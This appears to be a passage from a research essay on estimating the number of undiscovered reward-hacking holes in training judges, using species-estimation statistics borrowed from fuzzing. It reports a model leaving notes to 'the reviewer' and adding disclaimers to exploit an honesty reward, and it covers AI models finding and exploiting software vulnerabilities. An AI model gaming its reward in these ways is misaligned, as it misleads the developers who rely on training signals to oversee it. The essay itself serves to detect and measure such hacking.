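Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated repairs without a dedicated attacker. In each of four rounds, they sampled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from the latest policy and used a gold reward model to choose the better answer in each pair. They then trained a new reward model, much smaller than the gold one, on these choices and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 steps.

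In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each policy started from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues mainly compared the rounds by KL divergence, so their results show that policies could change more before losing their gains, but not how many more training steps this took.

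Some of the improvement came from having more data. The best method kept all the earlier comparisons, so the fourth reward model learned from four times as many as the first. The first had only 1,000, fewer than the minimum Gao and colleagues had found necessary, so it may have been weak for that reason alone. But reward models trained on only the latest round's comparisons also prevented the collapse. They had no more data than the first, so it also helped that the examples came from policies that had already been optimized.

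A policy that has overoptimized against a judge may not recover when the judge is repaired. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of starting again from the original, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though they kept retraining the reward model. They also tried an intermediate method, starting each round from a blend of the previous round's final policy and the policy from which that round had started. Average scores then improved steadily, but the most overoptimized runs still did not recover.

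### When repairs fall behind

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes the same problem in the company's own training. In February, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version of the model from before it had learned these habits, and changed the environments (the training tasks and the systems that score them) so that it would not learn them again.

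By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and exploits and configuration errors appeared faster than staff could remove or fix them. In April, the company stopped all changes to the environments it was using for production models for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before use. During this time it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks and reward hacking.

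Each new environment can bring new holes to replace those that have been patched. Even if nobody changes the environments, a stronger policy can produce exploits that a weaker one could not, so a judge with no holes left for one policy may still have some for the next. In a later post, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

A backlog of repairs makes it hard to tell whether holes are running out. Suppose monitors find holes in the finite-stock judge from the first table, but staff can confirm and repair only one a week, and the log counts only confirmed holes. The log would show ten holes in each of the first three ten-week periods, although the monitors had found 26, nine and three. This steady rate would resemble the long-run record of a refilled stock, but it would reflect how fast the staff work.

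If training is how the holes are found, a backlog can also make the curve too flat. An unblocked exploit crowds out others, which stay hidden until developers fix the first hole. The next may then appear quickly, as it did when Lyu and colleagues blocked an exploit. The record would show a burst of discoveries even though the judge had gained no new holes.

Mistakes in review distort the count too. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training. A log of confirmed problems would miss these holes, or record their discovery only when a reviewer accepted a later warning.

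The month without changes was a good opportunity to test whether the holes were running out, because new environments could not add more. If new flags had fallen from week to week while the search stayed equally thorough, that would have been evidence that they were. But Anthropic was rebuilding its review process at the same time, and it published only the overall share of environments flagged, not when it flagged them.

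## How can the holes not yet found be estimated?

A list of repaired holes is little help in estimating how many remain, but a record of how often each one turned up can help more. Suppose two searches of the same length each find 30 kinds of exploit. In the first, every kind appears dozens of times, while in the second, 20 of the 30 appear only once. The second search has probably missed more kinds, because it could easily have missed the 20 it found only once.

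Ecologists face the same problem when they count species. Böhme mentions a survey in which 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods, belonging to 6,144 species, from less than half a hectare of rain forest. Even a survey that large can miss rare species, so ecologists have developed ways to estimate how many they missed.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "software testing and analysis as discovery of species", brought these methods to fuzzing. Each test input corresponds to an animal, and the program's behavior on that input, such as crashing at a particular line, corresponds to the species. For a judge, a sample could be one rollout or one whole training run, and the species would be the kind of exploit.

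Böhme argues that the ecologists' methods don't need software to behave continuously. Some engineers have objected that nobody can extrapolate from tested software to untested software, because it can work on one input and fail on the next, whereas tests at a few critical points on a bridge indicate how the rest will behave. The methods also need no assumption about how many species there are or how common each one is, but they do require that the samples are independent and that each species keeps the same probability throughout the search.

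### The chance of finding something new

Let f1 be the number of kinds that appeared exactly once in n samples. The Good–Turing estimate of the discovery probability, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, is

f1/n

Because the samples are independent, any of the n samples could equally well have come last. A sample in last place would have revealed a new kind only if no other sample was of the same kind, which is true of exactly f1 of the samples. The chance that the last sample was new is therefore about f1/n.

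The algebra gives the same result. A kind with probability p_i appears exactly once in n samples with probability n·p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1). Summing this over all kinds and dividing by n gives Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is the discovery probability after n − 1 samples. For large n, this is nearly the same as the discovery probability after n samples.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on the image library libjpeg-turbo, counting each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the chance was about 0.8 in a million.

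New paths became about nine times rarer between the 12-hour and 24-hour marks, but the time since the last discovery would have suggested they were becoming more common, because it was 18 minutes at the first mark and 31 seconds at the second. Developers who stop looking for holes because they haven't found one for a while are relying on a similarly erratic measure.

AFL found no crashes during that week, but the estimate still gives an upper bound on the chance of one. The first input to cause a crash would count as a new species, so a crash cannot be more likely than a new species. If Böhme had counted only crashes, f1 would have been zero and so would the estimate.

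Developers who have found no exploits in a judge could use the same method by sorting all the outputs it accepts into many narrow kinds. The chance that the next accepted output is of a new kind would then be an upper limit on the chance that it is a first exploit. But this limit covers only exploits that the gold standard can recognize.

### A lower limit on the number of kinds

The discovery probability does not show how many kinds remain. A 1% chance of something new could come from one undiscovered kind with a probability of 1% or from a thousand kinds with a probability of 0.001% each. The statistician Anne Chao argued in 1984 that it is therefore unreasonable to estimate the total directly, and proposed a lower limit:

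S + f1²/(2·f2)

Here S is the number of kinds found so far and f2 is the number that appeared exactly twice. If f2 is zero, the second term becomes f1(f1 − 1)/2.

If all kinds are equally common, each is expected to appear the same number of times, λ, during the search. If each is also rare in any one sample, the numbers of kinds that appear zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number of kinds not yet seen is therefore f1²/(2·f2), where f1 and f2 are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. If some kinds are rarer than others, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number of unseen kinds is at least this large, and it can be much larger.

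The limit applies to average counts, so the figure from a single search can still be too high. It was both too high and too low at different times in the libjpeg-turbo search:

| Time | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chao's estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 6,371 |
| 24 hours | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 5,392 | not reported | not reported | 5,408 |

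At 12 hours, the "lower limit" was nearly a thousand paths above the final estimate. At 24 hours, it implied that about 107 paths remained to be found, but AFL found about 300 in the rest of the week.

### An example with 20 training runs

Suppose developers train the same policy against the same judge 20 times, changing only the random seed, and record which exploit takes over first in each run. Suppose they find six kinds of exploit, which come first in 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 runs. Two kinds appeared once and one appeared twice, so the chance that the next run's first exploit will be a new kind is about 2/20, or 10%, and there are at least about 6 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 8 kinds in total.

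A related formula predicts how many kinds the developers will have seen after m more runs:

S + f0[1 − (1 − f1/(n·f0 + f1))^m]

Here f0 is the estimated number of unseen kinds, 2 in this case. After another 20 runs, the expected total is about 7.2, so the developers should find one or two more kinds. Ecologists usually advise against extrapolating beyond this point, which is twice the original number of samples.

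With only 20 runs, these estimates are very rough. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is less than 1/n for n runs. For 20 runs, this guarantees only that the typical error is below about 22 percentage points, which is not much use when the estimate is 10%. For 2,000 runs, the typical error would be below about 2.2 points.

The example also counts only exploits that can come first in a run. Because a successful exploit crowds out the others, each run reveals little about the rest. If one hole has much higher exposure than any other, all 20 runs might exploit it first. Then f1 would be zero, and the estimates would be one kind of exploit in total and no chance of finding another, even if the judge had many other holes.

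### Counting every exploit in a run

Developers could learn more by listing every kind of exploit that earned a reward in each run, including those that never took over. One run can then contain several new kinds, so f1/n estimates the expected number of new kinds in the next run instead of the chance of finding at least one.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows how much the estimate can change when inputs are counted instead of code blocks. In its example, the hundredth test input reaches a long, rarely used part of a program, and the number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Good–Turing divides that number by the hundred inputs and gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such block. Only three of the hundred did, so the estimated chance that the next input reaches new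 code is 3%.

They compared the two methods on eight real programs, using a fuzzer without coverage feedback. The median error of their method was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who stopped when the Good–Turing estimate fell below a chosen threshold would have wasted about seven times as much time as one who used their method.

The same correction works for training runs. Suppose nine kinds of exploit each appeared in only one of 20 runs, with five in the same run and the other four in separate runs. The next run should reveal 9/20, or 0.45, new kinds on average. But the chance that it reveals anything new is about 25%, because only five of the 20 runs contained a kind that appeared in no other run.

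### Comparing two searchers

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of holes from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use it to count animals. They mark and release the animals they catch, then check how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one team finds 12 holes in a judge and a second team, working separately, finds 10, including six that the first team also found. The first team found 60% of the second team's holes. If the second team's holes are a fair sample of all the holes, the first team found about 60% of the total. The total is then about 12/0.6, or 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain.

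Chao's method gives almost the same answer. Ten holes were found by only one team and six by both. For this kind of record, the formula's second term is halved when there are only two searches, which gives 16 + ½ × 10²/(2 × 6), or about 20.2.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the judge also has 20 holes that neither team could find because both relied on the same gold standard. The record would be the same, so the estimate would still be 20 when the true number was 40.

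The estimate can be too low even if the teams don't share a blind spot. Suppose a judge has 40 holes, and two teams working independently each have a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each team finds 20 holes, and 16.4 of these are found by both, so they would estimate a total of about 24. Together they have found 23.6, so they would conclude that almost none were left, when more than 16 remained.

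The estimate can also be too high. If one team looks for exploits in mathematical answers and the other in essays, they will find few of the same holes, which inflates the estimate. Chance also has a large effect when the numbers are this small. If the first two teams had found seven holes in common, the estimated number remaining would be about two, and if they had found five, it would be seven.

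The overlap also measures rediscovery, or how often two people find the same fault. Rescorla argued that a nearly endless supply of vulnerabilities makes rediscovery unlikely. Capture–recapture reverses this reasoning and treats a small overlap as evidence of a large supply. But rediscovery can also be rare because developers often repair a vulnerability soon after the first report, leaving others little time to find it independently. Two teams searching a judge should therefore both finish before anyone patches it or shares results.

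### When are two exploits the same?

All these methods require someone to decide which exploits are of the same kind, and small changes in the answer can have large effects. In the example with 20 runs, someone might argue that the two exploits seen once are really the same, or that the kind seen twice is really two different kinds:

| Labels | Runs for each kind | Chance of a new kind | Estimated minimum number of kinds |
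|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 10% | 8 |
| Two rare kinds merged | 8, 5, 3, 2, 2 | 0% | 5 |
| One rare kind split | 8, 5, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 13 |

Relabeling just two runs could therefore change the estimate from no missing kinds of exploit to nearly half missing. The estimates depend almost entirely on the rare exploits, which developers have the fewest examples of and probably understand least.

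*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that software vulnerabilities can't be counted in the usual way. Whether a behavior is a vulnerability depends on a security policy, and policies differ between organizations and change over time. For example, a domain name server, which looks up internet addresses, may answer queries from anyone. Some owners want this, but it is a vulnerability for owners who want the server to answer only their own network. Counting the holes in a judge raises a similar problem, because two developers may disagree about whether flattering the user makes an answer worse.

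Spring also cites Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behavioral property. Spring concludes that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited, and recommends distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks.

The theorem rules out a method that lists every vulnerability in every program, but it does not show how many vulnerabilities a particular program has. If a judge has unlimited holes, developers should ask how likely the next sample is to reveal a new one instead of how many are left, because that probability is still meaningful. Suppose a judge has infinitely many holes, the first with a probability of 1/2 per sample, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. After 1,000 samples from a fixed policy, the chance that the next one reveals a new hole is only about 1 in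 700.

### When the search changes as it goes

The methods so far assume that each kind keeps the same probability, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes the probabilities whenever it saves a new seed. Böhme calls the resulting error adaptive bias. After ten minutes of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements, and the extrapolation formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes. AFL actually executed 83.3%, because it had reached a new part of the program.

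Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimates of residual risk are systematically and substantially too low for coverage-guided ("greybox") fuzzers. A fuzzer becomes more likely to hit a given undiscovered error as it collects better seeds, but the estimates rely on the record from earlier in the search, when that chance was lower. A tester might have to fuzz for orders of magnitude longer than the estimate suggests to reach an acceptable level of risk.

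They proposed two kinds of estimator to correct for this. The first, Reset, counts as singletons only the kinds seen once since the fuzzer added its latest seed, or one of its last few seeds. The second, Mean Local, makes a separate Good–Turing estimate for each seed and averages them, weighted by how often the fuzzer chooses each seed.

Lee and Böhme later tested both methods in 24-hour searches. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the Reset estimates were about 2,600 times too low and the Mean Local estimates about 70 times too high, so the two estimates for the same search typically differed by a factor of more than 100,000. The correction for kinds that appear together reduced Mean Local's error to a factor of about 33.

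Mean Local at least errs on the safe side, because testers who rely on it will stop too late instead of too early. But the chance of reaching new code is already a very cautious upper limit on the chance of finding a bug, because most new code contains no bug, just as most new kinds of accepted output would not be exploits. In separate tests without coverage feedback, on four programs with known bugs, Lee and Böhme's improved estimate was still roughly 40 to 350 times the actual chance of finding a new bug, and the ordinary Good–Turing estimate was about 120 to 3,600 times that chance.

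Another approach predicts how quickly a fuzzer will reach new code. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues take many stretches of a search and shuffle the inputs within each one. Each shuffled stretch approximates a search whose probabilities stayed fixed at their average for that stretch. The researchers estimate the discovery rate from each one, plot the rates against time on logarithmic scales, then fit a straight line to the later rates and extend it.

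They tested this on five programs with 30 week-long searches each. For four of them, the method's error was at most a tenth of the standard ecological formula's. The advantage was especially clear for long-range predictions, up to three times the length of the search so far. However, the method depends on the straight line continuing, so it has the same weakness as growth-model forecasts.

Researchers designed these corrections for fuzzers, not for training. In training, rewards make a policy repeat an exploit it has already found. Suppose one kind of exploit appears in most of a run's 76,800 rollouts and three other kinds appear once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next rollout reveals a new kind is then 1 in 25,600. That may be roughly right for the policy at the end of the run, but only because the policy has stopped exploring. A new run from the original policy could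 easily find another kind.

Treating each run as one sample, as in the example with 20 runs, avoids this problem. Training can adapt freely within a run, provided that every run starts from the same policy and nothing carries over to the next. Böhme similarly recommends restoring the same state before each test of a program that remembers earlier inputs. The judge's verdicts can be random as long as their probabilities stay the same. But the estimate applies only to new runs with the same starting policy, judge and training recipe.

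### Tests of the estimated total

Chao's limit and its relatives have a worse record than Good–Turing. Böhme tested Chao's formula on six programs, fuzzing each ten times for 100 hours. The average error fell below 10% within 12 hours for four of the programs and within 48 hours for the other two. However, Böhme could not know the true number of paths, so he used the formula's own estimate at 100 hours as the correct answer. The error would therefore disappear by the end even if the final estimate was wrong.

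Longer runs are a better test of Böhme's formula. After six hours on the XML library libxml2, the fuzzer had found an average of 5,071 paths, an estimated 57.3% of the total, which implies a total of about 8,900. After 800 hours it had found an average of 10,846, with no sign that the search was complete.

*Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) compared seven estimators, including three versions of Chao's, on five small programs that a fuzzer could explore completely and six real ones that it could not. On the small programs, six of the seven estimators eventually came within 15% of the right total. On the real programs, all seven predicted "false peaks", totals that the fuzzer later passed.

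For the media program FFmpeg, the estimates made after one day were far too low. The fuzzer had reached 15,296 blocks of code by then, and the estimated totals ranged from 15,362 to 17,237, but after a week it had reached 22,555. The estimates also differed much more after a week, ranging from 22,685 to 75,424. For the JSON library JsonCpp, all seven estimates after three hours were 1,095 blocks, which the fuzzer had already reached, but it reached 1,124 by the end of the week.

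Adaptive bias alone doesn't explain these errors. Liyanage and colleagues also simulated searches in which every block kept a fixed probability, based on how often the fuzzer had reached it during the week. The estimates still contained almost no information about the total until the search reached about a tenth of the length needed to find everything. After that, they soon came within 3% of the total. Testers can't tell whether they have reached that point without knowing how long a complete search would take.

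One proposed sign that few kinds of hole remain unseen is that the number seen once (f1) has fallen to the number seen twice. If all kinds are equally common, this happens when each has appeared twice on average. About 14% of the kinds are then still unseen and 27% have appeared once, so f1 is a safe upper limit on the number remaining. But if there were also a thousand kinds too rare to have appeared, both counts would be the same and the limit would be far too low.

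It is not yet known whether real programs contain enough very rare kinds to cause this problem. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test the sign, and they published their plan as *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* before running the experiments. They will check whether fuzzers with and without coverage feedback give matching estimates once the two counts are equal. They will also generate artificial programs in which they know exactly how much code a fuzzer can reach.

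### A record that could support an estimate

Most training experiments don't record enough data for these methods. Lyu and colleagues, for example, looked only for 14 kinds of exploit they already knew. Estimating unseen kinds requires a search that can detect unfamiliar ones.

A better record would start with many runs of the same policy, judge and recipe, each with a different random seed. With n runs, the smallest non-zero Good–Turing estimate is 1/n, so developers need at least 100 runs to estimate a chance as low as 1%. This is expensive but possible for small models. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs, though with 33 recipes.

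The developers should save every rollout with its step, its reward and the judge's verdict. Recording only the onset would capture just the exploit that took over, whereas a full log also contains exploits that earned a few rewards and then disappeared. A hundred runs as long as those of Lyu and colleagues would produce 7.7 million rollouts, too many to read. Developers could check a random sample of accepted outputs against the gold standard, but they would miss most exploits that occurred only once. To use the full log, they need an automated gold standard, and the estimate will leave out any exploit that this standard fails to recognize.

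Labels should describe the cause of an exploit instead of its wording. One possible rule counts two exploits as the same if a single narrow correction to the judge would stop both. The KataGo attacks could count as one hole or nine depending on the rule, so developers should choose it before they see the results and repeat the estimate with a broader rule and a narrower one. It would also help if the people assigning labels didn't know which run or team each exploit came from.

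The record should also include runs that end without exploitation. Of the 33 runs in which Lyu and colleagues planted patterns, 21 ended this way. Suppose the 20 runs in the earlier example were the only ones with exploitation out of 50. The chance that the next run reveals a new first exploit would then be 2/50, or 4%, and the earlier figure of 10% would apply only to runs in which exploitation occurred. The log should also give the length of each run, because a run that stopped at step 300 might have exploited a hole that takes longer to find if it had continued to step 600.

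To find holes that training never finds first, developers can block the known exploits and train again from the original policy. Blocking each exploit with a separate rule is better than retraining the judge, because retraining could change its verdicts on other outputs. Each round needs its own estimate, since blocking an exploit changes the chances of finding each of the others. If 20 runs with six exploits blocked reveal five new ones, there are at least 11 in total, so the original estimate of at least eight was correct but far too low.

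Developers can test the method on their own record. They can use the first half of the runs to predict how many new kinds of exploit the second half will contain, then compare the prediction with the actual count. An accurate prediction would not rule out a large number of very rare holes, but an inaccurate one would show that the estimates are unreliable even over the range the developers have already searched.

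## Does a search that finds nothing new mean few holes are left?

An estimate based on one search applies only to more of the same search. In the formula for S(n), each fault's hit probability depends on the searcher as well as the fault. One fuzzer might hit a fault once in a thousand inputs, while another could never produce the input that triggers it. Saturation therefore depends on both the searcher and the target. In 2026, AI systems began searching programs that people had fuzzed for years, which showed how much one kind of search can miss that another can find.

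### Old bugs in heavily fuzzed code

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that Anthropic's model found in FFmpeg. Each video frame consists of numbered slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table showing which slice each part of the frame belongs to. The table uses 65,535 to mean "no slice", but if a frame has 65,536 slices, one of them actually has that number. FFmpeg then treats empty space as part of that slice and writes outside its allotted memory. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010.

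Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without triggering the flaw, according to Anthropic. Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so small random changes almost never produce a frame with 65,536. Coverage feedback probably helps little, because an extra slice mostly runs code that the fuzzer has already reached. A language model can read the code and work out which slice count would trigger the flaw.

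On a larger scale, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that developers of the Firefox web browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, and 423 in April 2026. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of the bugs fixed in April, including 180 that Mozilla rated high severity. Extrapolating from the steady 2025 rate would have predicted less than a tenth of the April total.

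Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old, and one was in code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively. Another appeared only when a table had more than 65,535 rows. Others needed conditions that a fuzzer would not normally create, such as a malicious domain name server or a user choosing a color.

Besides changing the model, Mozilla had built a system in which models could write and run their own tests, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found many bugs with this system. Mozilla says better models improved every stage of the process, but it does not compare the models on the same code with the same budget.

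Carlini and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. They ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects, and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, while Mythos Preview produced 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten fully patched programs, which neither of the others did. But these figures come from the company that makes the models, and the models may have used different amounts of computing per run.

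Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in a networking feature that OpenBSD's developers added in 1998. The flaw was therefore present for nearly all of the seven and a half years in which Ozment and Schechter saw discoveries of old vulnerabilities slow down. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and also found several dozen other problems.

Running more searchers of the same kind may not reveal what they all miss. The eight fuzzers that Bundt and colleagues tested missed the same 50 natural bugs, even though proofs of concept were available for 35 of them.

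### A quiet scan of curl

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review, Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting known flaws, but was less sure that it was much better at finding bugs. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits for the work, so earlier models might have found many of the same bugs if someone had spent as much on running them.

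Epoch AI also relied on a scan of curl, a program and code library that billions of devices use to transfer data. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, by curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes how someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to examine 178,000 lines of code in early May. The resulting report listed five vulnerabilities and no memory-safety flaws. curl's security team accepted one of the five and rated it low severity. curl's developers had already fuzzed the code for years and made 200 to 300 fixes after scans with other AI tools. Epoch AI inferred that those tools had found everything Mythos Preview could have found.

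But many vulnerabilities remained. SecurityWeek reports that curl's June release fixed 18, a record for a single update, including one from March 2001. The next release fixed nine. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the October release fixed another 22, one of which was only the third high-severity flaw in curl since 2021. A researcher at Anthropic found that flaw with the company's OSS Scanner service.

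Some of these vulnerabilities may have been new, but the scan missed at least two that were already there in May. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* describes a memory-safety flaw in every version from 7.44.0 to 8.21.0, the June release. curl's *CVE-2026-10536* describes another in every version from 7.88.0 to 8.20.0, the latest release at the time of the scan.

These discoveries undermine Epoch AI's inference from the curl scan, but they support its point about effort. The security company AISLE (2026), which found six of the vulnerabilities fixed in June, says that Stenberg's post about the scan prompted a wave of research. Any one search could still find little. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026 mentions a security engineer who had just spent a week on curl, presumably using OpenAI's models, and found one confirmed vulnerability. In the week before that email, the number of vulnerabilities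 waiting for the next release rose from 13 to 18.

### When the policy changes

A judge can seem to have no holes left when tested against one policy, then fail against another. Suppose a judge has 30 holes. A weak policy exploits ten of them once every 1,000 outputs each, on average, and the other 20 once every billion outputs each. After 100,000 outputs, it has almost certainly found the first ten, and the chance that the next output reveals a new hole is about 1 in 50 million.

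The developers then train a stronger policy, which initially exploits each of the 20 remaining holes once in 100,000 outputs. The chance that an output reveals a new hole is now 1 in 5,000. With 256 rollouts per step, the first new exploit should appear after about 20 steps. The earlier estimate was correct for the weak policy but did not apply to the stronger one, even though the judge had not changed.

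New prompts can have a similar effect. Qwen 3 32B rarely used exploits in EleutherAI's tests unless the prompt told it to look for them. A longer run can also have this effect, because training keeps changing what the policy writes, and an exploit it never produced at step 300 may be common by step 3,000.

A stronger policy won't necessarily exploit every hole more often. If it can solve more problems honestly, correct answers compete with exploits. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, exploits did not spread on the easy problems. Model size doesn't reliably predict cheating either. When Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models of similar size on the same contaminated data, the models cheated at very different rates. Developers therefore need to measure how often the new policy exploits each hole instead of scaling up the old policy's rates.

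### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Some probabilities are too small to measure by sampling but can be calculated. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular text gives the chance that the model would write it, even if that chance is one in a trillion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such calculations to predict how a model would respond to the most dangerous of a large number of prompts.

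They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behavior its elicitation probability, p. Most prompts have a very small p, but a few have a much larger one. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score:

−ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples, suggests that under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then along this line −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in n.

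Suppose one prompt in 100 elicits a behavior with a probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 with a probability of at least 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third each time prompts become ten times rarer, one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have at least 1.7%. A developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably see nothing wrong, but 100,000 prompts are likely to include one that produces the behavior about once in 60 attempts.

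Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the scores was less accurate, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The better method's average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of its forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten.

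The same calculation could show which training problem is most likely to produce the first exploit. An average propensity can't show this, because an average of 1 in 100,000 could mean that one problem in 10,000 has a 10% chance of producing an exploit per answer and the rest have none. With eight answers to such a problem, the chance of at least one exploit is 57%.

However, the method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. It also assumes a fixed model, so a forecast for a policy in training becomes less reliable with every update. Developers must also specify the behavior in advance, and can therefore forecast a rare exploit they know about but not an unfamiliar one.

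### Importance sampling of rare exploits

In another experiment, EleutherAI tried to estimate exploit rates during training while they were still very low. It used importance sampling, which draws samples from a model that exploits holes often and weights each one by how likely the original model was to produce it.

Suppose a model begins its reasoning with a certain opening once in 10 million answers, and goes on to write an exploit in 20% of those cases. These exploits appear in one answer in 50 million, far too few to find by ordinary sampling. If a second model writes the same opening once in 100 answers, we can collect many examples from it and let the original model continue each one. Each example gets a weight of 10^(−7)/10^(−2), or 0.00001, because the original model is 100,000 times less likely to write the opening. The estimated rate is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.00001, or one in 50 million,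 which matches the true rate.

The second model has to write openings that lead to exploits but that the original model could plausibly have written. EleutherAI made such a model by fine-tuning a copy of the original, GPT-OSS 20B, on coding problems followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between. When the copy later reasoned before answering, it often reasoned towards an exploit, in wording the original might have used.

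The original model was learning from examples of exploits, and EleutherAI measured how often it used other kinds of exploits. The table compares the importance-sampling estimates with rates from direct sampling.

| Checkpoint | Rate from direct sampling | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
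| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 44% | 110% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were about 60 to 100,000 times too low. The last estimate was an impossible 110%, because a few samples with very large weights can dominate the result.

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a typical estimate is too low if the second model rarely writes the openings that matter most. That happened here because many early exploits seemed accidental, with the model reasoning innocently and happening to write code that exploited the hole. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. The second model usually wrote openings that aimed at an exploit, so it rarely produced this innocent reasoning. By checkpoint 44, only about 17% of the exploits lacked such words, and the estimate was much closer to the right answer.

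A low estimate is therefore poor evidence that a hole will stay unexploited, but the trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI used the trend over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed 10% of answers. Ranking the cases by this trend put all six that later passed 10% above all ten that did not. Tracking the probability of example exploits, without any reasoning before them, predicted no better than chance.

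This was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models it had not trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish those models from the one it had trained on them. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the trend would predict exploitation in reinforcement learning.

### Fuzzing a judge before training

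Fuzzing a judge directly can reveal holes that the current policy would almost never find. Ray did this by giving the same outputs to two checkers, one with planted bugs and one with stricter rules. An output that the first accepted and the second rejected was a possible exploit. Developers could save these outputs and test every new version of the judge on them, whichever policy they planned to train.

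Ray also tested open-source checkers that had no planted bugs. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray had labeled wrong. In all ten, the correct value appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer. This counts as a hole only if the designers require a marked answer. A second mathematics checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read fewer answer formats.

The third checker, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls. It could not parse any of them, so the test never reached the rules that Ray wanted to examine. The lack of exploits is therefore not evidence that the checker is sound.

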